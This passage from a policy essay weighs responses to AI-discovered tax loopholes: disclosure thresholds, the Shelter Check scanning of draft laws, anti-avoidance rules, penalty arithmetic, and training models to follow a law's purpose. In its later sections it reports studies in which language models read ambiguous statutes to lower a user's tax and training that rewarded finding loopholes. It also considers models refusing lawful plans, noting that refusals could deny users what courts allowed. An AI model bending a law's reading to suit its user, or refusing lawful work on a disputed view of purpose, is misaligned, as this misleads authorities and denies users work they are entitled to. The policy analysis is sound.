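The pension example shows that size alone is a poor test. The rule would also need either a second condition, such as the presence of a contrived step, or a list of exemptions. American law already has a narrower neutral duty. Corporations with at least $10 million in assets must tell the IRS about tax positions for which they have set money aside in their audited accounts. A company confident of winning may set nothing aside and therefore have nothing to report.

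A size threshold would also treat people differently in practice, since mostly rich people and large companies would reach it. Speck (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, introduces a review of Alex Raskolnikov's *Taxation and Formal Equality* with the idea that law should make no formal distinction between people based on their wealth. A threshold is formally consistent with this idea because it applies to the plan, not the person. Rich people and large companies also account for the largest single losses, which is a reasonable ground for asking more of them.

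### Governments searching their own laws

If a government found its loopholes before others did, it would need fewer reports of them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues propose software called Shelter Check for this purpose. Congress, the IRS and judges would run each draft law, ruling or opinion through it to see whether the new text, combined with existing law, would let people avoid tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues illustrate the idea with a plan that the accounting firm PwC sold to American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries.

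Suppose a subsidiary held $100 million. Paying it to the American parent as a dividend could have cost up to $35 million in tax at the 35 percent rate of the time. PwC's plan worked as follows:

1. The parent sets up a new US company.
2. The foreign subsidiary gives the new company the $100 million together with some of its own shares, and receives shares in the new company in return.
3. The new company passes the cash to the parent.

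US law taxed such investments by foreign subsidiaries in American property, but measured them by their tax basis. According to PwC, a 1974 IRS ruling made the subsidiary's basis in its new shares zero, so the taxable amount was also zero. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after it learned of the plan.

Shelter Check might have flagged the combination in 1974, before the IRS issued the ruling. A zero basis normally hurts taxpayers because it increases their gain when they sell, so the drafters had little reason to suspect that the ruling would help anyone avoid tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore recommend testing strict rules as well as generous ones. But they chose the example with hindsight, and their software did not exist when they wrote.

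Searching a draft ruling for loopholes is much cheaper than searching all existing law. If there are 100,000 legal texts and each comparison costs one cent, comparing the draft with every existing text costs $1,000, while comparing every pair of existing texts costs about $50 million. The advantage shrinks if a loophole depends on three texts, because the draft must then be checked against every pair of existing texts.

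Fratrič and colleagues suggest that public bodies or outside groups could test every new law and store the results in a public database. Their program works from one coded reading of the law at a time, so they would add other readings. Publication would let outsiders check whether the government had acted, but it would also give taxpayers a list of loopholes to try. Liu and colleagues also propose stress-testing rules before they take effect. They call the results hypotheses, not legal advice, and want experts to verify each one.

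Shapiro starts from software engineering, where Microsoft used a model checker to find faults in device drivers before release. A model checker is a program that searches for ways other software can break a stated requirement. Law is harder to check this way because a statute rarely states its purpose as precisely as a programmer can state what a driver must never do, and a machine needs that precision to run a test. Tax may be easier than most fields, since a checker could at least look for deductions that exceed any real loss.

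Unlike disclosure, a search for loopholes needs no cooperation from the people who profit from them, raises no question of legal privilege, and can find a loophole before anyone uses it. But it can't show who is using a loophole, and it will miss some. Blair-Stanek and colleagues consider missed strategies more dangerous than false alarms, because tax lawyers can dismiss a bad idea fairly easily but struggle to foresee a good one.

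Governments would also need the staff and the will to act. Ringe and Folkerts, whom Schneier quotes, believe lawmakers will have to "significantly harden" the legislative process, for example by using advanced AI. Some groundwork exists. The TUM Legal Tech Group in Munich, which works with German ministries, has a project on AI-supported drafting of tax law. In Britain, Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) reported that HMRC used AI mainly to assess the risk of tax returns and detect VAT fraud. It also calls for new legal safeguards before AI makes decisions about taxpayers. Testing a draft law with AI raises fewer such concerns because it involves no decisions about individuals.

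### General anti-avoidance rules

In Gregory's case, the Supreme Court looked past the wording of the rules and applied a broad standard. Many countries have since written such standards into law. The UK's general anti-abuse rule covers arrangements that cannot "reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A 2010 US law denies tax benefits in many cases unless the deal meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax.

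These rules take away the benefit, which disclosure cannot do. They also cover plans that nobody foresaw, so a person or machine gains less by rewording an old trick. Their main weakness is that the authority must still find the plan. They also leave honest taxpayers less sure of what they owe. A judge may still side with the taxpayer, as an appeals court did when business owners combined retirement accounts with export companies.

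AI could strain these standards because officials have to apply them case by case. HMRC must ask an independent panel for an opinion before it uses the anti-abuse rule. It can apply one opinion to other people who used an equivalent scheme, so it may not need a separate opinion for each of a thousand identical plans from one chatbot, but it would find that many plans much harder to deal with if they differed in substance.

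Some standards also depend on the taxpayer's purpose. Speck's November 2026 roundup introduces a paper by Joshua Blank and Ari Glogower on such rules, which tax law shares with criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. A company could say that it only told its agent to increase profit and had no tax purpose. The UK rule limits this defence because the test is whether it would be reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. The agent's records could help answer that question.

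Outside tax, broad standards are less common. Antitrust law plays a similar role for some drug patent tactics, but many regulators can enforce only the rules as written. For example, a haulage company that keeps within the limits on drivers' hours may have broken no law, even if its drivers are very tired.

### Liability for those who profit

Some critics of disclosure penalties, such as the Chartered Institute of Taxation, would rather punish the people who create abusive schemes. This would spare advisers who misjudge a complicated reporting rule. The objection is that officials have to find a scheme before they can punish its creator.

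A simple model shows how much this matters. Let T be the tax a plan saves, p the chance that the authority finds and defeats it, and s the penalty as a share of T. If it succeeds, the authority takes back the tax and adds the penalty, so the average cost to the user is:

p × (1 + s) × T

On average, the plan loses money only if p × (1 + s) is greater than 1, where p is the chance of detection and s is the penalty as a share of the tax saved. With a 20 percent penalty, p would have to exceed 83 percent. If p is 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 900 percent of the tax saved, and if p is 50 percent, it would have to exceed 100 percent. The model leaves out interest, fees and damage to reputation, but it explains why liability works poorly for secret plans.

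Liability also requires somebody to have done something wrong. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on the UK's approach to AI regulation, recommends general principles for criminal liability when AI agents take part in illegal activities, instead of amending dozens of laws separately. Such principles would help with fraud but not with a lawful loophole. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adds that agents are not legal persons and that it may be difficult to hold a company's founder responsible for what those agents do on their own.

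Lawmakers could make the user return the gain even if nobody was at fault. In tax, this would work much like a general anti-avoidance rule. In other fields it could reach further, such as by making a drug company repay what it earned from stacked delays. But the company could fairly object that it had obeyed the law as it stood. Making the developer pay would raise another problem, because it may earn only a small part of a subscription fee from a plan that saves the user millions.

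### Training models to respect a law's purpose

The remaining alternative is to build models that decline to exploit loopholes or at least warn their users. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods. Developers could put legal principles into training, instructions or filters. They would also have to decide whether a model should read a law by its text or by its purpose. If the drug company's model read for purpose, it might refuse to time new patents to the end of each stay, even though the law allowed it.

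This would prevent some loopholes from being used, in tax and elsewhere, without anyone having to file or read a report. It might also restore part of the check that a careful adviser provides. Kolt and colleagues present it as a minimum standard for safe AI and say it cannot replace regulation or liability.

The hardest problem is deciding what a law's purpose is. A model trained to reject the plan with retirement accounts and export companies would have denied its users something the court allowed. If a few companies train most of the models, their reading of a disputed law could limit what millions of people try, even though no judge or legislature has decided the question. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems which never contest established interpretations would also cause problems. A warning would therefore be safer than a refusal when the law's purpose is unclear.

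*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to a related difficulty. Ambiguous principles can lead to inconsistent behaviour, and current systems sometimes fail to follow even simple rules. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) includes tests that suggest a way to measure this. A model has to interpret an ambiguous tax statute while trying to minimise tax, and it exploits a loophole if it reads the same sentence differently depending on which reading lowers the tax.

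A law might exempt "income from farms and shops below $10,000", where the limit could apply to both kinds of income or only to shops. A trained model should give the same reading to a rich farmer, who gains if the limit covers only shops, as to a tax inspector. If the readings differed, that would show that the model was interpreting the law to suit its user, though matching readings don't prove that it has interpreted the law's purpose correctly.

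Training a model to seek profit may undermine efforts to train it to follow the purpose of rules. In SocioHack, standard adjustments to training slowed the discovery of loopholes without changing what the model was rewarded for. None taught the model what the rules were for, so a better method might do more. Even then, users could switch to a less restrictive model or remove the restrictions from one they run at home.

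### Which measures work together

Officials could use software to search the law for schemes to list before anyone uses them. Under the Shelter Check proposal, experts would review each strategy the software found. The IRS could then make the plausible ones reportable, revoke a ruling they relied on, or ask for a change in the law. Reports would show which gaps people were using and what the software had missed. But publicly naming a strategy that nobody has used would advertise it, so closing the gap quickly is better when possible.

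Some tax laws already combine broad standards with incentives to disclose. Under the 2010 US law, the penalty for a deal without economic substance is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the deal and 40 percent if not. In Canada, a taxpayer who discloses a transaction avoids the 25 percent penalty under the general anti-avoidance rule.

The Son of BOSS taxpayer who saves $198,000 shows when such a discount works. Suppose the IRS has a 60 percent chance of defeating a disclosed plan and a 10 percent chance of defeating a hidden one, but the chance for a hidden plan also rises to 60 percent if the IRS has already found the loophole through its own search and knows what to look for in tax returns.

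| | Average cost if disclosed | Average cost if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| IRS does not know the loophole | $142,560 | $27,720 |
| IRS has found it through its own search | $142,560 | $166,320 |

Staying silent costs the taxpayer less in the first row, despite the higher penalty, while disclosing costs less in the second. In both rows, the plan still saves more than it costs on average, so the IRS would need a larger penalty or a change in the law to stop it.

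Measures can also undermine each other. Britain's upfront tax bills, for example, discouraged promoters from disclosing schemes. Strict refusals by well-monitored AI services could similarly push users towards models whose conversations nobody keeps. Lawmakers who want loopholes reported should therefore reserve the harshest consequences for using or hiding a loophole rather than reporting it.
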